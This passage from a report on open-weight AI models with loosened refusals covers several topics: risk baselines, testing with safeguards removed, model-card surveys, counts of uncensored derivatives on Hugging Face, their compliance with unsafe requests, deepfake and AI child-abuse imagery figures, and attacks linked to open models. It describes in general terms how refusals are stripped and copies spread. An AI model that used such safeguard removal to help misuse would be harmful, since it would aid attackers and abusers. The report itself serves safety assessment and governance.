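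Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. The baseline moved during their own assessment as other companies released new models, which made gpt-oss easier to justify. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI says those models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly raised the state of the art on biology.

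Hacking ability has risen in the same way. The best open-weight score on ExploitBench rose from 24% to 32% in the month between the launches of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reported that the company had cut hacking data from that model. In December, AISI found that openly available models had become more capable while the gap between open and closed models had stayed about the same. A developer that looked only at the gap would miss that increase.

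Measurement error makes the allowance even looser. Some of OpenAI's margins of error were several percentage points wide. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own July report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. When results vary this much, a developer can attribute a real improvement to measurement error.

### Three replies

A fixed ceiling would stop the series in the illustration at model D. Alongside its marginal comparison, OpenAI used a fixed ceiling, its High level, which does not change when competitors publish new models. It is hard to decide where to set such a ceiling and to tell when a model has reached it. OpenAI defines its High level by how much a novice would gain, and most of its tests measured harmless substitutes for that gain.

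A ceiling also binds only the developers who adopt it. Once someone else has published a model above the ceiling, withholding a similar one prevents little harm and gives up its benefits. The ceiling therefore matters most for the developer who would be first to exceed it.

Another reply is to compare each model with what people could do without AI, using search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. That baseline also changes, but a new model release does not raise it. The Apertus team made this comparison when it checked weapons instructions against the web. Its method could not show whether the model gave people more help than those tools, because a model might help a novice by explaining mistakes or saving time even if every fact is already online. Testing this properly would require giving some people the model and others only ordinary tools, then measuring how well each group did.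 Such a trial is expensive and, for the most dangerous subjects, hard to run safely.

Thinking Machines puts more weight on whether defenders are ready. If companies have already patched the flaws a model can find, a more capable model may do less damage than a weaker one would have a year earlier. On this view, the baseline can keep rising as long as defences improve too. The lag between closed and open models partly supports this argument.

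But a lag only gives defenders time to prepare, and they may not use it. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet worked out how to measure readiness or what should lead it to pause a release. The argument also suits hacking better than biology, where there is no equivalent of a software patch that spreads within days.

For the most severe harms, a fixed ceiling is the best of these replies despite its problems, because it is the only one that defines when a developer should stop. Below the ceiling, marginal risk remains useful if developers name the comparison models and also report the gain over a baseline from a fixed date. Someone who only loosens a public model's refusals can simply test the derivative against a non-refusing version of its parent.

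### What the tests miss

A test with safeguards removed measures what the testers could get out of a model at the time. After release, other people may later train the weights with better methods or data. Wallace and colleagues did not try training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and say that more training of this kind might have raised the scores further. A developer can repeat the test when new methods appear, but if the result is worse, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

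Tools can also change the result without any change to the weights. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology version came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. The browser hardly helped with hacking, and the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts. Other software might have helped more, such as a program that divides a long attack among several copies of the model. OpenAI used fairly simple agent software, which Wallace and colleagues list among the reasons they may have underestimated the model.

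Even a competent tester can get less out of a model than its users do. Testers usually have less time than users will, and nobody pays them to find the one setup that works. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. In its July hacking study, AISI did not look for the best setup for each open model, and it says that it probably underestimated the models' abilities slightly.

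The cost of each attempt also matters. AISI estimated that, at listed prices, a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A test that allows every model ten attempts does not account for this difference. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts might not help if the model always fails at the same step, so testers should report how the success rate changes with the number of attempts.

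Because of these gaps, the true worst case is probably higher than the measured one. A developer should therefore leave a margin below any ceiling and treat a score just under the ceiling as a reason for more testing.

Everyday harms need a different test. A person in a mental health crisis who asks a chatbot about self-harm is unlikely to have altered the model first, so its default refusals and supportive answers can protect them even though an attacker could remove both. Testers learn almost nothing about this protection by removing the safeguards that provide it. Refusal rates are only slightly more useful, because they don't measure whether a refusal was cold or an answer was helpful.

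Thinking Machines filled this gap with Handshake AI's tests on vulnerable users. The Apertus team asked questions based on dangerous health claims to see whether the models would correct the claims. The models consistently did so in English, German, French and Italian but not in Serbian, a failure that an English-only test would have missed.

The team decided not to delay the release over this, partly because its models did better than other commonly used open-weight models. This marginal-risk argument works less well for health advice than for weapons. A determined attacker looks for the most helpful model, so one more weak model adds little risk. Someone who asks for health advice usually relies on whichever model they are already using, so the existence of a worse one does not protect them.

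The developer of a lightly filtered model has particular reason to test how it responds to suicidal users, because loosening refusals on fiction or security research can also change those responses. Testers should try such conversations on the exact version the developer plans to publish, in every language it is meant to support.

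## Surveys of what developers document

A developer's tests help other people only if the published results are detailed enough to interpret. Several research groups have surveyed what developers disclose. Nearly every popular open-weight model has a model card, but few developers explain how they filtered the training data, and fewer report what the model can do once it stops refusing. Derivatives tend to have less detailed documentation than the models they are based on, and many lightly filtered models are derivatives.

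### Cards, dataset documentation and use policies

A model card describes a model's origin, uses, limits and test results. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face later adopted it. A Hugging Face card is a text file with a header of machine-readable tags, such as the licence and the parent model.

Dataset documentation covers the training data's sources and licences, and what the developer removed and how. It can be part of the model card or a separate document. Xu and colleagues list every dataset they used for Apertus 1.5, with its version and licence, and anyone can download the data. Most developers publish much less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

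A use policy lists what people may not do with a model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that a model card informs people, a use policy tells them what the developer considers acceptable, and a licence can bind them legally. A policy generally has no legal force unless the licence incorporates it. Apache 2.0, the most common licence among the models they studied, grants rights too broad to allow limits on use. For example, Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0 and does not mention the policy on their cards.

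### What the surveys found

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. All but two had a model card, 85% stated a licence and 75% included safety information, but only 21% had a use policy.

The figure for safety information is probably too high, because the researchers searched for keywords. Their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that only mentioned a model's capabilities could count as discussing these risks. Just over half of the models matched that list. A card could also match by warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing any tests.

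A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how much safety language its card contained. The developer mattered more, and cards from Meta and Google contained more safety language than those from Alibaba.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 Hugging Face model cards from October 2022. About 74% described the model's training, but only 17% discussed its limitations and 15% its evaluation. Among the cards for the 100 most popular models, 39% discussed limitations and 47% discussed evaluation.

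Those cards predate most current chat models, but newer work has also found large gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers 97,940 attempts to generate bills of materials (machine-readable lists of what went into a model) from Hugging Face pages. Information from model cards was the least complete of five categories, averaging 19.5%. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of about 1.9 million models had a tag naming their training datasets. That figure somewhat understates disclosure, since developers can describe the data in the card's text without adding a tag.

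Casper and colleagues asked the questions most relevant to open-weight releases. In October 2025 they identified the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads that had released a foundation model that year. They then read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most popular model family, looking for five kinds of safeguard. Curating data for safety was the only safeguard that more than one developer mentioned.

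| What the developer wrote about curating data for safety | Model families |
|---|---|
| A section of its own | Granite-3.3 |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Phi-4 |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3, Gemma3 |
| Nothing | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B, GLM-4.5 |

Some of the paragraph-length accounts concern filtering in later training stages, not in pretraining, where its effects seem to last longest. Only OpenAI reported testing altered versions of its model, gpt-oss. No developer mentioned training its model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing copies. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video models, most of which other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The reports on FLUX and Wan2.x briefly mentioned curating data for safety, but the reports on the six models mentioned none of the other safeguards.

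Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have used a safeguard without documenting it. Their count of tests is also out of date, because Thinking Machines and the Apertus team have since reported testing model versions that did not refuse requests.

Companies that publish model weights vary widely in how much else they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build, test and distribute their main models. IBM, which publishes weights, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30.

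The 13 companies averaged about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. But some of the decline is real, since they found that some companies no longer disclosed facts they had published before. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to collect themselves.

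The index is a poor checklist for a lightly filtered model, because many points depend on facts an open-weight developer may never learn, such as how many people use the model and where they live. But several indicators would suit release guidance well. They cover how the developer processed its data, whether outsiders could repeat its risk tests, whether its safeguards worked, what changed between versions, and how to report a flaw.

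### What happens when other people copy the model

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million Hugging Face models, found that a derivative's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's, a loss of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A short card can be adequate if it links to the parent's, but the parent's card describes a different model, and its account of refusals may be wrong for a derivative that refuses less.

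In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, including Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and used keywords to narrow them to about 1,300. They then used a language model to check whether each model card described the model's task, training method, dataset and safety. They chose models to test from those with the highest-scoring cards, and some of those cards still had no notes on safety.

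Some model cards do not identify the direct parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that about 60% of more than 800,000 models had no card or had one with no useful information about the model they came from. Cards that did name an ancestor often gave the original model and left out the versions in between. If one of those versions had its refusals removed, people who download the latest model may not know. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps from an original.

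Some developers also drop the parent model's use restrictions. In the *Anatomy* study, about 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, usually a less restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence required anyone who passed on a derivative to include its terms, which restricted sexually explicit uses. Yet developers who changed the licence on a Gemma derivative most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts such uses.

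There is less evidence about repackaged copies, which people usually make from somebody else's model. 10a Labs counted 73 repackaged copies of the Dolphin model that Venice.ai commissioned. Whoever uploads a copy writes its card, and it is unclear how many of these cards keep the original's warnings. Chae and colleagues list the loss of safety information from one version of a model to the next as an unsolved problem. They suggest digitally signed cards and software that would let hosts carry the information over automatically.

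Until hosts do this, a developer can publish its own compressed copies with the full card attached, so fewer people need copies made by others. It can also put the most important warning in the card's first few lines, which a hurried uploader is most likely to copy.

### What a lightly filtered model's card should add

Data filtering is the safeguard developers mention most, but Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computation it spent on filtering. Without those facts, readers cannot judge the filtering or tell why it worked for one model and failed for another. A useful entry would name the subjects the filter targeted, the stage of training and the share of documents removed. It would also compare the model's scores with those of an unfiltered version. Moonshot made this comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro but did not publish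 the test.

None of these surveys covered which refusals a developer had reduced, or why. Chae and colleagues' proposed "safety card" has no field for this either. Its fields cover how the model responds to direct requests for harmful help, fictional framings and gradual escalation, on the assumption that more refusal is better. A model built to discuss malware with security staff would look like a failure. Its developer should list, by subject, the refusals it kept, loosened and removed, with a reason for each change.

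The card should also state what the model can do when it does not refuse. For a derivative, it should report the comparison with a non-refusing version of the parent. The developer should also repeat some ordinary tests. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports that models from two families made more optimistic predictions and used fewer words of uncertainty after their refusals were removed, on a task that the original models had never refused. Their expressed confidence fell in one family and rose in the other, so a developer cannot assume that results from another model apply.

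### A worked model card

Suppose the person in the earlier legal example, who fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, calls the result Larch-24B. Larch, its parent model Alder and all the figures below are invented.

| Field | Entry for Larch-24B, version 1.0 | Could one person fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Fine-tuned from Alder-24B-Instruct 2.1, whose licence and use policy are attached. Alder's developer reports filtering hazardous biology from pretraining but gives no amounts. | Yes, apart from the parent's training data |
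| Changes made | Loosened refusals on malware analysis, attack logs and violent fiction, because Alder refused 38% of 200 routine security questions. Kept refusals on weapons, suicide methods and sexual content involving children. | Yes |
| Data removed | Removed 1,140 of 212,000 fine-tuning documents (0.5%) that contained working malware or personal data, using a word list and then reading the matches. Removed nothing that Alder had already learned. | Yes, for the fine-tuning data |
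| Tests | Version 1.0, November 9–20, 2026. Refused 4% of the same 200 security questions. Scored 51% on hazardous biology, the same as a non-refusing version of Alder. Held 80 crisis conversations in English and German. Did not test other languages, web search or compressed copies. | Partly; worst-case tests of hacking or weapons need specialists |
| Known harmful behaviour | Writes working attack code for some published flaws. In 7 of the 80 crisis conversations, treated a user's remarks about self-harm as part of a story. | Partly; only what the tests and users reveal |
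| Intended users | Security staff and adult fiction writers who run the model themselves. Not for companion apps, public chatbots or children. | Yes |
| Recommended outside filters | Anyone offering Larch to other people should check requests and answers for suicide risk, weapons and child abuse material. Not tested with any particular filter. | Yes, though testing a filter takes more work |
| Contact for reports | An email address that the developer checks weekly, and the host's reporting button for urgent cases. The developer passes on faults that also affect Alder. | Yes, for as long as the person keeps checking |
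| Conditions for withdrawal | Downloads stop if tests show more help with weapons than Alder gives, or if Larch produces sexual content involving children. The card stays up with an explanation. Existing copies will keep working. | Yes, for the official download |

One person could fill in most of this card honestly. Liang and colleagues found that a detailed card of about 600 words took an average of 40 minutes to write, although the writer was a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research and did not have to run safety tests. The tests for Larch would take days, but the developer could also use the results to decide whether the model was ready to publish.

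The entry on outside filters is easier to fill in than it looks, because several companies publish models made for filtering. Casper and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard. Larch's developer could try one of them on the seven failed conversations and report the result in the next version of the card.

Version numbers and dates matter because a card goes out of date as soon as someone alters the model. Under Chae and colleagues' template, the developer of a derivative model may refer to the parent model's card but not copy it word for word, and must repeat the safety tests after any significant change. A gated download would help corrections reach people who already have the model. The Apertus project uses one to record that each downloader accepts its use policy and to send updates to people who deploy the model.

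### Whether documentation changes what people do

There is little evidence that a good model card makes people use a model more safely. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately. This could be a drawback for a lightly filtered model, since a better card might spread it further without making its users more careful.

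Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform consumers. They reply that model cards are for developers, who have more technical skill and more reason to read them. That is plausible for a company choosing a model for a product. After reading about the crisis conversations, the company might avoid Larch or add a filter. It is much less plausible for someone who downloads Larch to chat at home, and a person who intends harm will ignore the warnings.

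Developers also have an incentive to present their models favorably, and some leave out inconvenient comparisons. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight series to date without publicly assessing it against the company's safety framework. Open weights partly remedy this because outsiders can rerun any test that the model card describes precisely enough.

The main argument for documentation is therefore that it helps people who build on, test or host models. No one yet knows whether it reduces misuse, as Chae and colleagues concede. They propose tracking misuse across models with better and worse documentation, and running experiments on how downstream developers behave. For example, researchers could give half of a model's deployers a model card that recommends an outside filter, then count how many in each half install one.

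### Whether it helps people who want to cause harm

A very detailed card could also help people misuse the model. In Chae and colleagues' template, the developer names the most effective method of bypassing the model's safety measures and the least effort it took. A public card should say that people can remove the refusals but not explain how. Developers get credit in Wan and colleagues' index for publishing the prompts and code behind risk tests, which is good scientific practice but unwise for some tests of weapons-related risks.

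Other details are much safer to publish. A score on a public multiple-choice test gives a malicious reader little that they could not learn by running it themselves. But a list of the documents that a biology filter removed would give them a reading list, and a transcript of a successful answer about weapons could be directly useful to them. A developer can reasonably publish each test's subject, date, model version, number of questions and score while keeping the sensitive prompts, answers and document lists private.

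Developers usually compromise by publishing a summary and sharing the details with vetted parties, such as government institutes and independent testers. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and outside reviewers who saw unpublished details persuaded it to add a test, whose results were less favourable to release. However, Thinking Machines published its conclusion about Inkling without any scores, so readers have to trust the company. A developer that withholds details should at least publish the scores and name whoever saw the rest.

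The developer of Larch may struggle to find a vetted reviewer, since government institutes focus on the most capable models. If a test result seems too dangerous even to summarise, the developer should not publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could reproduce the result.

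## Studies of lightly filtered models in circulation

Model cards are too incomplete to show how many lightly filtered models people have published, so researchers have searched hosting sites and counted them. Three large studies of Hugging Face each found roughly 9,000 to 12,000 of these models, including copies. Deleting a model seldom takes it out of circulation. There is much less evidence about harm, because most use is private.

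### The 10a Labs count

The most recent of the three is the September 2026 study by 10a Labs. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, that people use to label models without refusals, and reviewed everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. They collected 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected 30% as false matches.

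That left 3,471 original models, 8,164 repackaged copies (compressed or converted versions that run on ordinary computers), 547 models made by merging others, and 178 training datasets. Uploaders published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when software that automated much of the work became popular, and about 338 a month after that. At least 1,055 accounts have published an original, though 61% published only one.

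According to 10a Labs, nearly four fifths of these models are derivatives of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen or Mistral AI's models. Derivatives retain what their base models learned in pretraining, so if those four companies filtered hazardous biology out of their pretraining data, the change would affect thousands of models whose makers had not considered the issue.

The derivatives also tend to be small. About 41% have between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. The typical model in the count is therefore far weaker than those governments test for hacking ability. People modify the largest models too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed have appeared since its release.

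The study's automatic classifier labelled 411 of the 1,643 GitHub applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing refusals. It labelled none as harmless, even among the document-processing tools. "Designed for hacking" is also a doubtful test of malice, because companies hire people to break into their own systems with much the same tools.

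No one checked the 25% figure by hand, so it could be much too high or too low. Reading 200 randomly chosen applications would have taken a few days and given an independent estimate of the malicious share, accurate to about six percentage points.

Few of the applications seem to have many users. Together they have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, an average of seven each. But the number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

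This growth coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program and online library that makes models easy to run at home, and began before the jump in the supply of models. About 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin models power 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers them ready to use. Estimates of misuse should probably focus more on the few models that a popular host makes convenient than on the total number of models.

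### Why copies outlast the original

Someone who repackages a model downloads the weights, converts them to a smaller or more convenient format, and uploads the result from their own account. The copy runs without the original, so it stays up even if the developer or Hugging Face deletes the original. Some copies are on private computers or on hosts that Hugging Face does not control.

If Hugging Face deleted all 3,471 originals, the 8,164 repackaged copies in the count would still be available. The maker of an original usually doesn't control whether it is repackaged. Only 24% of the accounts that published originals also published copies, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. At least one of the large repackagers takes public requests, so a model that people want will probably be copied whether or not its developer cooperates.

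The originals averaged 2.4 copies each, but the number varied widely. One prolific account's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged just under two. Some obscure models presumably have no copies, and deleting one of those soon after release might take it out of circulation, though uncopied models are also the least likely to do much damage.

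Copying is far more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and one of them made 36%. 10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the system because a host could affect more of the supply by acting against a few repackagers than against a thousand producers. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, although 10a Labs says further copies of its files remain elsewhere.

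Acting against repackagers would also have drawbacks. One of the three is a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, so closing that account would remove a lot of harmless work. The effect also might not last, because these accounts dominate by having automated a routine job that others could automate too.

### Why the totals differ

Two studies published a year earlier seem to disagree with 10a Labs' count of 3,471 models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598, even though fewer models existed then.

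| | 10a Labs | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they found models | Keywords and prolific accounts, then a language model to sort the results | Keywords, then fixed rules to exclude other kinds of software | Links to models and datasets already known to lack safeguards |
| What they counted | Models whose makers deliberately removed safety behaviour, with copies listed separately | Text models matching a keyword, copies included | Models without safeguards, including copies and base models |
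| Total | 3,471 originals, 8,164 copies and 547 merged models | 8,608 | 11,598 |
| Models they tested | None | 20 | 84 |

Most of the disagreement comes from how copies are counted. Sokhansanj counted every matching page on Hugging Face as a model, for a total of 8,608, and the account with the most pages (1,593) repackages existing models. The comparable figure from 10a Labs, which includes copies and merged models as well as originals, is 12,182. The increase is about what one would expect from six more months of uploads and a different list of keywords.

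The keywords determine which models the search can find. Sokhansanj's list included "roleplay", which picks up models trained for storytelling without any attempt to remove their refusals. A keyword search also misses any model whose maker described it in neutral terms.

Lin and colleagues designed their method to find those unlabelled models. They started with 1,218 models they knew lacked safeguards and datasets they had classified in the same way. They then mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face descended from one another and from those datasets, and trained a program to infer which others lacked safeguards. The program would probably identify a model with an uninformative card if its maker had fine-tuned it on a dataset of harmful answers.

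The researchers tested 84 of the models they had identified, and all 84 lacked safeguards. By the usual statistical rule, finding no errors in a sample of that size means that the true error rate is probably below 4%. Their total is therefore the best checked of the three, though the sample can't be used to estimate how many models the program missed.

Their definition is also the broadest, covering any model without proper safeguards, including base models that never had any. The most downloaded entry, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that Mistral AI published itself. 10a Labs would not count it as an original because nobody removed anything from it. The broader definition is more useful for release guidance, since a base model without refusals is lightly filtered however it got that way, but 10a Labs' definition is better for measuring how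 many people deliberately remove safeguards.

The three totals overlap heavily, so adding them would count many models more than once. They are also small compared with the rest of Hugging Face, which held more than two million models when Sokhansanj collected the data.

### How often the models comply

Sokhansanj also tested whether these models behave as labeled, by sending 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and crime, to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. In the September 2025 preprint, the modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. The journal version, published a month later, gives 80.0% and 19.2%. 10a Labs quotes the preprint's figure.

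Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to judge the answers and compared its judgments with a human reading of 300 answers. The two agreed on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of cases. The judging was therefore sound, but the sample was narrow. Sokhansanj chose the 20 models partly because they were the largest and newest in their families, and they make up about 0.2% of the models counted.

The choice of requests can change a compliance rate more than the choice of model. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested five open-weight models, which complied with 14.7% of requests about trafficking and 85.7% of requests about surveillance. The subject of the request explained 36% of the variation, and the model explained 15%. A developer's rate for its own model may therefore not be comparable with Sokhansanj's 80% unless it uses the same 50 requests.

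Sokhansanj also counted partial answers as compliance, and the score does not measure whether the advice would have worked. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion, but this does not mean they are as capable.

### Image models

Studies of image models offer evidence closer to actual harm, because many of these models have only one plausible use. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict real people, most of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In total, people had downloaded the variants just under 15 million times since late 2022.

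Many of the descriptions and tags indicated that the variants were meant for sexual images. The hosts' terms appeared to forbid this, but Hawkins and colleagues found loopholes and weak enforcement. A variant built to produce sexual images of one named woman has a much clearer purpose than a text model that never refuses, which might help a novelist or a fraudster.

Hawkins and colleagues think they saw only a fraction of the problem, since many people keep such variants on their own machines or share them privately. The download figure is also a poor guide to the number of images made, because one person can make thousands with a single variant and another may download ten variants and use none.

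The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Other measures for the same two years rose much faster. The video figures below come from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), and the figures for reports come from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

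| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images and videos | About 7,040, working back from the 14% rise | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| AI-generated videos alone | 13 | 3,440 | Up more than 260-fold |
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |

All three rises are real, but any one of them would be misleading on its own. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, the number of still images fell by about a third while the number of videos rose from almost none to thousands. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, reports that 65% of the AI-generated videos fell into the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

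AI-generated material is still a small share of what the charity handles. IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, so the 491 that contained realistic AI material were about one in 635. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* points out that some offenders generate large sets of pictures of the same child, so the number of images is not the number of victims.

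More recent figures come from Report Remove, a UK service that under-18s can use to report sexual images of themselves that someone has shared or might share. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the child believed were fake, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. There were 397 in the whole of 2025. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary photo-editing software.

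The IWF's totals do not show which model produced an image. The link to open-weight models comes from findings, cited by Casper and colleagues, that altered open-weight generators are the most common tools for making this material. The IWF figures show that the harm is growing and shifting to video, but not how much of it would still have happened if one particular developer had filtered its data better.

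### From downloads to users

Counts of text models are less direct evidence of harm. An uploaded model has no effect until someone downloads it, and most people who download one may never ask it for anything dangerous. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 models, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single popular model of the time.

Hugging Face does not publish the number of separate users, and download counts can overstate it because someone who runs a model on rented servers may download it again each time a new server starts. The counts can also understate it, because Hugging Face gave no download count for about 10% of the models, and one download can serve thousands of people if the downloader builds a website on it.

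Lin and colleagues looked for such websites and found 52 in seven directories of AI tools. These web applications ran on models without safeguards and offered erotic role-play, hacking help and similar services. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. The researchers also found 32 listings about these models on three underground forums, where experienced members taught newcomers how to use them. These numbers are much smaller than 11,598, but they are better evidence of criminal interest because they reflect what people did with the models.

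Another approach is to scan the internet for machines running open models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan, carried out with the company Censys, that found 175,000 publicly reachable machines running such models in 130 countries. A core of 23,000 generated most of the activity. Nearly half of all the machines were set up to let the model use tools, for example to run code.

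Those machines lack the monitoring that a commercial service normally provides. But many probably run ordinary models for ordinary purposes, and their owners may not realise that strangers can reach them. The scan also misses any computer behind a home router or company firewall, where a careful criminal would keep one.

### The argument from missing attacks

If lightly filtered models were as dangerous as some people fear, we might expect to see the harm by now. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks in August 2026, has become the test case. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors.

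A week later Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that the weights had been public for more than a month and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He quotes the passage in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). According to *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* (Blanco, 2026), nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model at that point.

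Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had offered only to trusted defenders since April because of its hacking ability. He argued that if criminals could already download an equivalent model and society was coping, an accidental release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. He expected existing problems to accelerate and cause more incidents, but he did not expect a new kind of disaster. He considered the prediction that open models would cripple computer infrastructure testable, and thought the evidence so far was against it.

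Investigators may not know which model an attacker used, because they work from what the intruder leaves behind, such as logs and scripts on the victim's servers. A model that helped write those scripts on the attacker's own computer may leave no trace that identifies it. The operator of a closed model, by contrast, can see suspicious requests and publish a report about them.

Public records will therefore overstate the role of closed models. Blanco reports Lambert's observation that most attacks publicly linked to AI involved closed models, but this would be so even if attackers preferred open ones. They have reason to, since the security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models while dedicated teams are watching for misuse. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) favours releasing more open weights and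 says that AI has not transformed attackers' work so far, so he has no motive to exaggerate attackers' use of open models.

Some predictions can be tested even though attacks are hard to attribute to a particular model. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down a country's banks or power stations, people would have noticed the damage without knowing which model was responsible. Lambert's argument is therefore reasonable evidence against the most extreme forecasts, at least over the first month. It is weak evidence about ordinary break-ins, which could have become more common without anyone connecting them to a model.

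Investigators do sometimes find a link. In July, Poireault reported in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. A more serious case followed in October, after Lambert's first essay. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), an attacker with suspected links to China took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including three in a network affiliated with the US government.

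The Israeli security company Dream recovered files from that operation, including an installation of Anthropic's Claude Code and credentials for a hacking platform set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The attacker had apparently combined closed and open-weight models, so the case does not clearly support either side of the debate. The evidence also does not show how much each model contributed, or whether the attacker used downloaded weights or the companies' online services. Without the recovered files, Dream would have had little evidence beyond the style of the code.

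Many other breaches have no such evidence. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list more than a dozen security failures and outages from a few weeks in the autumn, including the loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They do not link any of these incidents to a particular AI model, so we can only guess whether open-weight models played a part.

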